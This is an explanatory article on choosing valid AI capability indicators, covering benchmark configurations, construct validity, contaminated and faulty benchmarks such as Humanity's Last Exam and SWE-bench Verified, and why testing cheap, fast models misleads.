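# Choosing valid indicators of AI capability, and why testing fast, cheap models misleads

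## What an AI capability indicator is and which questions it can answer

An AI capability indicator is a measurement people use to infer what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. The most common kind is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repairs to real software, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 hard, four-option multiple-choice science questions. Companies publish such scores when they release a model, buyers use them to choose products, and governments use them to judge whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack. People rely on tests because nobody can yet list a language model's abilities by inspecting the enormous set of numbers that training produces.

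Inferring ability from a benchmark score can go wrong in two ways. The tasks may test something other than the ability the benchmark is named after, which is a failure of construct validity. Or the tester may draw conclusions about AI in general from a speed-optimised model, which is a model (or a setting of one) designed to answer quickly and cheaply but is less capable as a result.

### How a score comes about

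A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments of words. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper about the mental capacities of such models, gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach the model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". Developers charge for their models by the token, and testers also use tokens to limit how much work a model does.

To produce a score, a tester first picks an exact version of a model and sets its reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. For anything longer than a single question, the tester also needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold passes the task to the model, runs any commands the model writes and returns the results. It repeats this until the model submits an answer or exhausts its token budget,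 the most text it may process on one task. A scoring rule then turns the submission into a number. It may compare a letter with the answer key, run a program's test suite, or have a second language model grade the answer.

All of this together is the configuration, and a score describes the whole configuration. Charts normally show only the model's name and a percentage, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe their configuration in unusual detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call from the scaffold. The model had a command line and Python as tools, and each attempt allowed 10 million tokens and up to 999 submissions. It made five attempts at each of 86 tasks under each of two feedback rules, and unit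 tests decided whether a task counted as solved.

A model's score can depend on the token budget it is given, as an invented example shows. A company sells a model called Heron, and a tester gives it 100 faulty programs to repair, with 200,000 tokens for each. Heron repairs 40. Of the 60 failures, 35 are wrong repairs and 25 are runs that hit the token limit before finishing. The tester then raises the budget to a million tokens per program and changes nothing else. Fifteen of the 25 interrupted runs now end in a correct repair, and the score rises to 55. A rival that scores 48 on either budget would rank above Heron in the first test and below it in the second, even though Heron itself has not changed.

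Real differences can be this large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax found a 23-percentage-point gap between two software interfaces to the same model on another benchmark. The prompt and sampling settings matter less. When Epoch AI varied them for one model on GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions.

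The computer on which a model works can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks constant and varied only the machine resources, from strict limits to no limits. The score rose by 6 points. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the model try heavier methods that tighter limits had made impossible, so the test with looser limits partly measured something different.

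Elicitation is setting up a test so that a model shows what it can do. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools, a scaffold, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A tester who skips them will probably underestimate the model. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network for AI measurement, defines elicitation as bringing out abilities at the level relevant to the question, which need not be the highest level the model can reach.

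### The model and the product

Most people use AI models only through products, and they can't tell from a product's name which model they are using. In October 2026 OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT, which has more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the company's count. Paying customers got GPT-6 Sol, while those on the free plan and the cheap Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, powers the "Pro" setting on the more expensive plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

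The model can also change during the week, because a subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model at medium effort. Conversely, one model can give very different service. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* explains that a single model supplies both the instant replies and the deeper reasoning. A person who reports only "I asked ChatGPT" therefore leaves out most of the configuration.

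The gap between the free and paid plans is large on at least one test. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous*, a French news report, cites OpenAI's internal evaluation of web research, on which the paid model led the free one by about a dozen points in each generation. Moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 raised scores by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. On those figures, the free version of GPT-6 still scores roughly ten points below the paid version of the previous generation.

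### Five questions, five tests

"How good is AI?" is too vague to test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define their purpose first, because every later choice depends on it. Most of what people want from a capability indicator falls under five purposes, and each needs its own test.

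| Question | Model to test | Settings and budget |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best AI do now? | The strongest model in existence, with a statement of whether unreleased models count | High reasoning effort, the best tools and scaffold, and a budget so large that more tokens stop helping |
| What does an ordinary user get? | The default model on that user's plan | The product's own settings and limits, with everyday prompts |
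| What does a given sum buy? | Every plausible model, cheap and dear | Equal total spending on each, including retries and checking |
| What could a well-funded misuser achieve? | The strongest model that such a person could obtain | Expert elicitation, a large budget, and safeguards as weak as the misuser could make them |
| How fast is the limit moving? | The strongest model at each of several dates | The same scoring rule and the same wide range of budgets at every date |

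The top row describes a capability-maximised configuration, which is the strongest available model with the reasoning effort, tools and budget that bring out its best performance. The model has to be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, for example, presents Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. The right scaffold also depends on the question. Epoch AI considers a plain standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the frontier can do.

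The opposite applies when the question is about ordinary users. To measure how reliable free ChatGPT's medical answers are, a tester should use Luna at its default settings and word the questions as patients do. A result from Astra at high effort would apply to a service that free users don't have. The tester should also record the date, because the free plan's default model and limits can change, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

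The number of tasks a budget can complete depends on both the model's price and its success rate. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input and $40 for output with Astra, and $2 and $10 with Sol. Suppose an attempt at an office task uses 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Each attempt costs $6 with Astra and $1.50 with Sol, so $600 pays for 100 attempts with Astra or 400 with Sol. If Astra succeeds 60% of the time and Sol 20%, Astra completes 60 tasks and Sol 80, so the weaker model is the better value. If the success rates on harder tasks are 40% and 5%, Astra completes 40 and Sol 20.

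In a review of such measures, the evaluator METR distinguishes the score a model reaches at a fixed level of spending from the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The second has no finite value if the model cannot reach the score, so Sol's low price doesn't help on a task it never completes. METR also notes that spending should ideally include every cost, and checking 400 attempts to find 80 good ones may cost more than the tokens did.

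A well-funded misuser can pay to draw out capabilities that ordinary users never see. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about access and misuse by people with fewer means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers as well as the expected use of the model. What misusers can get from a model also depends on their skill, since someone without expert knowledge may be unable to write a good prompt or recognise a correct answer.

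Fast, free models mislead most when they are used to measure how quickly the frontier of AI capability is moving, because a series of their results looks like a trend. Each point reflects what a company could afford to give away on that date. The line jumps when the company moves free users to a larger model, even if the frontier hasn't moved, and it stays flat when a new frontier model is available only on expensive plans. Small test budgets add another error. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually show their advantage at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, so a small-budget test can understate progress by more with each generation. Results that require large budgets still matter because, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes, a capability that needs an impractical number of tokens today may soon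 become practical as prices fall or training improves.

### Why success and failure carry different weight

If a model produces a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem, then AI can prove that theorem, however many other attempts fail. If the model fails, the tester has learned only that this configuration failed on this occasion. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished in a similar way between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI using a false-belief test, which measures whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model that cannot reply in the format the test requires may still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers.

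A model can fail a task for many reasons besides inability. The budget may run out, as it did for Heron. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" never received separate letters, so the error is closer to a problem with its input than with its reasoning. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a dispute over tests of reasoning by analogy. Some researchers took a drop in scores as evidence that models lack the ability, and others replied that the altered problems also required counting. Infrastructure errors can also end a task. This happened in almost 6% of tasks in Anthropic's strictest setup, though most of those would have failed anyway.

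A pass can be much stronger evidence than a failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. A tester thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks some ability. Under a restrictive configuration, a model with the ability passes a test task 30% of the time, and one without it passes 1% of the time, through luck or a grading error. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 41%. If a less restrictive configuration lets a model with the ability pass 95% of the time, and the 1% rate stays the same, a failure lowers the probability to 5%.

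The same calculation shows why the success has to be sound. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and if the 1% becomes 25%, a pass raises the probability to only 55%. NAAIMES also warns that models may find the answers online or come across solution files left in the test environment. Even a sound success doesn't show how often the model will succeed. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries can solve it, which is enough for a mathematician with a proof checker but not for a clerk who needs every invoice right.

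It is hard to show that AI is unable to do something, because someone can always blame the setup for a failure. McFadyen and colleagues accept this about their own work: where more tokens brought little gain, the cause could be a real limit or a protocol that failed to draw the ability out. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation that may come from unstable output or ambiguous wording, and diagnoses a weakness only from consistent failure across similar items. If the strongest model keeps failing with good tools and a budget that has stopped making a difference, that is serious evidence of a present limit on AI, whereas repeated failure by Luna on its default settings is serious evidence only about Luna. If Luna succeeds, the result counts for the first question as well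 as the second, because whatever the free model can soundly do, AI can do.

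## Checking that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after

Even a careful configuration can't rescue a benchmark whose tasks don't match its name. A model may pass a "reasoning" test by recalling answers it saw in training, and a model that reasons well may fail one because the answer key is wrong. A check for such faults has five steps:

1. Define the ability closely enough that two people would agree on which tasks call for it.
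2. Show that the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of those tasks.
3. Rule out other ways of scoring well, such as remembering the answers, and other ways of scoring badly, such as a faulty answer key.
4. Test whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and agree less closely with measures of different abilities.
5. Limit the claim to what the benchmark tested.

The maker of a benchmark should check what it measures before releasing it, but anyone who relies on a score can do much of the checking afterwards. The check rarely shows that a benchmark is simply valid or invalid, because the same score can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

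### Concrete skills and abstract abilities

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes criteria, which testers can measure directly, from abstract constructs, which they can measure only through proxies. For example, accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct.

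Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also answer textbook questions is a short step, which a tester can check by giving it those questions. Inferring that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a larger step, and no single set of questions can settle whether it does, because expert reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking.

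Salaudeen and colleagues apply the distinction to GPQA, the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond. Broader claims based on the same accuracy score need more evidence to support them.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Kind of claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | A criterion, measured directly | The questions cover those subjects, and the result holds in other settings where the claim will apply |
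| The model will do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | A different criterion | GPQA scores predict scores in such exams |
| The model is good at reasoning | A construct | The questions cover the parts of reasoning, and scores agree with other reasoning tests and can be told apart from memorised knowledge |

The evidence for the claim in the top row is fairly good, because experts wrote the questions and experts score well above non-experts. The GPQA paper did not test whether scores predict later performance on specialised exams, so the second claim needs new data. The third claim needs even more data, and a model that had memorised a lot of chemistry could get the same score.

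Checking which inferences an imperfect benchmark supports is more useful than throwing it out. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a test that reliably predicts exam results can be used for that purpose even if people disagree about what else it measures.

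### Three accounts of validity

Claims about constructs are harder to check because nobody can measure reasoning directly and compare the result with a score on a reasoning test. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three of their solutions and asks which suits language models.

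Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, which together they called a nomological network. On this account, reasoning is the ability that people use to continue number series and complete syllogisms, that goes along with good working memory, and that has little to do with emotional intelligence. A benchmark maker has to write down these expected relations in advance, then test many models and check whether the scores follow them. Scores have convergent validity if they correlate with measures of related abilities, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with measures of unrelated ones.

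Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted attention to whether evidence supports each step from a score to its interpretation and use, including the consequences of that use. Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort patients by urgency because it did well on medical exam questions. The hospital would have to show that the model would do similarly well on other exam questions, that it would stay accurate when patients describe their own symptoms, and that its remaining mistakes are tolerable. Without that evidence, the benchmark would not be valid for this use, even if the model's score were excellent.

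Denny Borsboom set a stricter standard in 2004. A test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Meeting this standard for a reasoning benchmark would mean finding something inside the language model that is its reasoning ability and showing that it produces the right answers. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben judges the results for broad abilities like reasoning to be fragmentary.

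Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best foundation for current research. In his view, Borsboom's requires an assumption about models that researchers can't yet defend, and Messick and Kane's gives too little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them. Freiesleben adds that AI researchers have a practical advantage over psychologists, because they can easily give one model dozens of benchmarks, while it is hard to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

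His procedure starts with the network, then moves to test questions. For reasoning, he suggests borrowing the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. The researcher builds and checks a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence, combines the results into a weighted score for reasoning, and then compares that score with scores for the neighbouring abilities.

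If a model does very well at reasoning and badly at working memory, either a benchmark is faulty or the two abilities are less closely linked in models than in people. We can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature, but that is a rule of thumb. Following it too strictly would mean dismissing evidence that a theory of human minds doesn't fit language models.

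### What benchmark makers usually do

Few benchmark makers do anything this thorough. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts went through the remaining 522 and kept those that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models performed on it.

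For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two reviewers did this independently for a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so some of the percentages depend on the reviewer's judgement.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the articles therefore used a widely accepted definition.

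For 12.3% of benchmarks, the makers took all their tasks from datasets that were easy to get, and for another 27.0% they took some of them that way. (The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) Reusing convenient tasks can mislead. For example, contestants sit the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore doesn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

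Only 16.0% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 percentage points if the tasks can be treated as independent draws from a larger pool, so another model's 83% could easily be higher by chance. Comparing the two models task by task can reduce the uncertainty, but most published charts show only total scores.

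These figures measure how common good and bad practices are, but a benchmark with no statistical test may still rank two very different models correctly. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even so, only 53.4% of the articles met the low standard of offering any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, sample tasks properly, and admit the limits of reused data. They also recommend preparing for leaked answers, using statistics, studying the errors models make, and justifying the claim of validity. Isolating the ability is sometimes easy. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a strict format such as JSON. Benchmark makers can let a model try again, or test its formatting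 separately, to find out whether it lacked the answer or only got the format wrong.

Bean and colleagues tried the recommendations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new problems, stated what skills they required and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would matter less. They did not keep a secret set of problems or analyse the errors. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but want people to be more cautious about using it as evidence of logical reasoning.

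### Leaked answers, faulty keys and training towards the test

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, so a public benchmark can be included by accident. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems that resemble GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a probable sign of contamination. A model can benefit without memorising a whole answer. It may be enough that the training data included a discussion of the problem, or that the model can recognise which trick the question calls for.

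Training towards the test can raise scores even if no test questions have leaked. Researchers try many methods and keep those that improve a popular benchmark. After enough rounds, the methods they have kept suit that benchmark in particular. The model may still have learned something useful, but its score has risen faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

The usual defence is to keep some questions private. Makers of public benchmarks can also add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to filter the benchmark out of their training data, but this only works if developers search for it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave private test sets more weight in its combined index to prevent gaming.

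Faulty answer keys, by contrast, lower scores, and their effect grows as models improve. Imagine a test of 100 questions, 10 of which have a wrong answer in the key. A model that knows 40% of the answers will have about 64 marked wrong, about 4 of them because of the key. A model that knows 95% will have about 14 or 15 marked wrong, 9 or 10 of them because of the key. About two thirds of the stronger model's apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the key, so they are a poor guide to what AI still can't do.

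Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent case. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present it as a test at the frontier of human knowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They created it because models were already scoring above 90% on older tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. To limit shortcuts, Scale AI says, the organisers used AI search tools to find questions whose answers might be online, then checked these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to look up.

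The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which compared the answers in those two subjects with the published literature and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. The benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and its organisers had not required a full check of accuracy.

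Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Subject experts and AI models checked each question and answer, and the team then corrected and certified 1,143 items, according to OpenTrain's summary of the paper. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam. The original scores therefore understated what the models could do, unless the corrections also made the questions easier.

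The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 of them as reasoning questions and 500 as knowledge questions. The split is itself an improvement because it lets testers see whether a model that knows obscure facts also reasons well. But the smaller set isn't necessarily sounder, because if the editors dropped questions that models kept failing, scores would rise even where the original answer key was right. Users need to know how the questions were selected and what error rate remains. Scores on the 1,000 questions also aren't comparable with scores on the original 2,500.

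### Separating ability from model size

The fourth step of the check, comparing a benchmark with other measures, has a complication that psychologists don't face, because larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. Two mathematics tests will rank models similarly, but a mathematics test and a test of sarcasm may too. Similar rankings could simply mean that all the tests are measuring model size.

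Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate the two statistically. The paper uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles that range from logical deduction to spotting sarcasm. Across all pairs of tasks, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some, but far from all, of the agreement.

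The standard tool in psychology is the latent factor model, which for each test-taker takes the form

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L is how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e is measurement error, such as the effect of a confusingly worded task. The equation has no term for model size, so what looks like an ability can actually be size. A rival method from computer science, called observational scaling laws, effectively sets e to zero when extracting the abilities, so every quirk of every task ends up in the estimates of ability.

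Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term and adds size as an influence on the abilities:

f = w log n + ε,  x′ = Lf + e.

Here n is the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The weights w measure how much each ability grows with size, and ε is the part of an ability that size doesn't explain. A large model can therefore be weak at something for its size. The abilities then produce the scores, with error, because a model can have an ability and still lose marks on a badly worded task.

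The scores are written x′ because Kearns transforms them first. Apart from scaling constants, the formula is log[(x − c)/(1 − x)], where c is the score expected from pure guessing. This corrects for progress looking slower near the top and bottom of a test. With four options per question, a rise from 50% to 55% increases the transformed score by 0.29, and a rise from 90% to 95% increases it by 0.77.

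An ordinary factor model of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared and rose with model size. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor in other data and called it "artificial general ability". In the structured model, it split into three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and common-sense causes, and the third in keeping track of many steps, which mostly the largest models could do.

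Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but the results support this less firmly than the thesis suggests. A version with transformed scores but no size term produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the change seems to come from the transformation. All three factors also still rise with size. Adding size did improve the model on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity, but the version without it fitted the data slightly better overall.

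Prediction is the more practical test. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18 and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. In this sample, the two methods that estimate several abilities predicted much better than size alone. The difference between those two is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), although the abstract presents it as an advance in accuracy.

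Freiesleben advises starting from a theory of human abilities, but Kearns's thesis reports that Ilić and Gignac tried this in 2024 and could not make the Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories fit the scores of 591 language models. Kearns therefore prefers to derive the groupings from the models' results. But a factor found this way has no name, so calling it "reasoning" is again a human interpretation of a list of tasks. The sample is also limited to open models and multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard whose organisers closed it in March 2025 because it did not test newer reasoning and agent abilities.

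### SWE-bench Verified, step by step

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, is a good benchmark for trying the whole check because its own maker has published the evidence against it.

Defining the ability is already difficult. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a measure of how well models "solve real-world software issues", but the company also used it to track whether models could do software engineering autonomously, which is much broader. Fixing a described fault in existing code is close to a criterion, while autonomous software engineering is a construct that includes deciding what to build, designing it and maintaining it.

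The tasks sample the narrower ability reasonably well. Each comes from a real fault report in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, and three people reviewed each one for a clear description and suitable tests. This selection removed many vague requests, which are a common difficulty of the real job. The tasks also leave out other programming languages and private company code.

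SWE-bench Verified does not rule out other explanations for a model's score. A model is given a bug report and the code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. Some tests check that the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

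In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests checked for details that the task didn't require. One task was to improve how a Python tool handles type hints. Its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One of these came from a change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one. The remaining 7 had various other problems.

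The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the entire benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated. The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept bad repairs. If no model could pass the 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, while the best score at the time was 80.9%.

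GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. Skill alone would not have revealed the name, so the correct answer was evidence of memory. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get them out of three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answers away. For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the task description. In one case, Gemini did so from the task's identification number alone. The test shows that the models had seen part of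 the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained from it.

A tester can still try the fourth step, checking agreement with other measures, by giving the same models recent or private coding tasks. A model that ranks much higher on SWE-bench Verified than on these tasks has probably benefited from memorised answers or from training towards the test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026. The same probing found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

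A score of 80.9% means that the model, under a particular configuration, produced changes that passed the tests on about four in five selected faults from 12 well-known Python projects. It doesn't show that the model would manage four in five of a company's software tasks. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months, but better memory of the benchmark could account for some of that rise, so it doesn't show how much models improved at programming. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

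### Whether a flawed test can still rank models

Many people use benchmarks to find out which model is better, and a flawed test may still put models in the right order. If every model gets a faulty question wrong, they all lose the same marks.

There is evidence that imperfect benchmarks can still rank models correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made the grading of several tests more reliable in August, scores rose slightly and the overall ranking of models stayed largely the same. Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that methods which improve results on several shared benchmarks tend to help on new tasks. When models differ as much as a small model from 2023 and a frontier model from 2026, almost any test will rank them correctly.

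The argument depends on the faults affecting all models alike. Suppose that, of the 418 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI did not find faulty, an invented model called Alder solves 376 (90%) and another called Birch solves 355 (85%). If both fail all 82 faulty problems, Alder scores 75% overall and Birch 71%, which is the correct order. But if Birch has seen more of the benchmark in training, it might pass 31 of the faulty problems, as many as GPT-5.2 solved among those OpenAI thought almost impossible. Birch's total would then be 386, or 77%, and it would outscore Alder despite being worse at programming. Leading models often score this close together, and those are the comparisons people most want to make.

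A benchmark can also rank models correctly for the wrong reason. Larger models score higher on nearly every test, so a poor test of mathematics may still rank models well when they differ in size. That is fine for choosing a general-purpose model, but it doesn't help someone who needs the best model for mathematics among several of similar size, because the ranking depended on differences in size.

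Such a test can only rank models. A government that wants to know whether any model can find serious software flaws needs to know what the top model can do, which its rank doesn't show. People who track progress need the gaps between scores to be meaningful, but faulty questions shrink those gaps and leaked answers widen them. A buyer comparing two products that differ by 20 points can tolerate a few bad questions. Anyone who reads a plateau at 80% as the limit of AI's ability needs to check the failed 20% for faulty questions first.

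## Choosing which model to test

A sound benchmark still gives a misleading result if the tester runs it on the wrong model. Large developers each sell several models at very different prices. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Sol costs $2, according to Clubic. Webmasto's *Claude Haiku 5.5 tanıtıldı, fiyatı Haiku 4.5'in onda birine indi* (2026), a Turkish news report, lists the same two prices for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5 (for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens), and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. A twentyfold difference is a strong reason to test the cheaper model. How much its results reveal about the stronger one depends on how the developer made it cheaper and on what the test requires.

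### How developers make a model fast and cheap

Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models or exactly how they made them cheap, but the main methods are well known. The most direct method is to use fewer parameters. To produce one token, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter it uses, so a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters needs about 800 billion operations per token, and one with 20 billion needs about 40 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the large model takes up 800 gigabytes and needs many chips, while the small one takes up 40 gigabytes and fits on one. The chips have to read the parameters again for each new token, so a smaller model also runs faster. But a small model has less room for facts, so it does worst on obscure knowledge. It also tends to make more mistakes per step, which matters most in long tasks.

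Distillation makes up for part of this loss. The small model, called the student, learns to imitate a large one, called the teacher. Ordinary text shows only one continuation of each sentence, but a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the student might learn to give Canberra 92%, Sydney 5% and Melbourne 1%. Training then reduces the mismatch between the two models' probabilities, for which the usual measure is

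D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)].

Here p(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is zero when the two agree exactly. Developers can also train the student on answers the teacher has written. Either way, the student learns more from each example and ends up better than a model of its size would otherwise be. The student is weakest on problems unlike those in the teacher's examples, so it can score close to its teacher on familiar benchmark questions and well below it on unusual ones.

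Developers can also store each parameter less precisely. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts the invented large model from 800 gigabytes to about 200, and the model runs faster because the chips have less data to read. But each parameter can then take only 16 values instead of 65,536. Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm. Rounding to fewer bits adds small errors to every calculation, and these tend to do the most damage in long chains of reasoning. Testers can't tell a model's precision from its name, and two companies that host the same open model may run it at different precisions.

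Reducing the reasoning effort saves money without changing the model. If a model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, leaving out the reasoning cuts the output bill by 95%. Leaving it out matters little when the model can answer from memory, but it matters a great deal in mathematics, programming and planning, where the model has to work through intermediate steps. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with an effort setting, according to Anthropic's product page. At its highest effort, it scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a recent version of the command-line benchmark. At medium effort, the default, it scored only about 20%, according to Webmasto.

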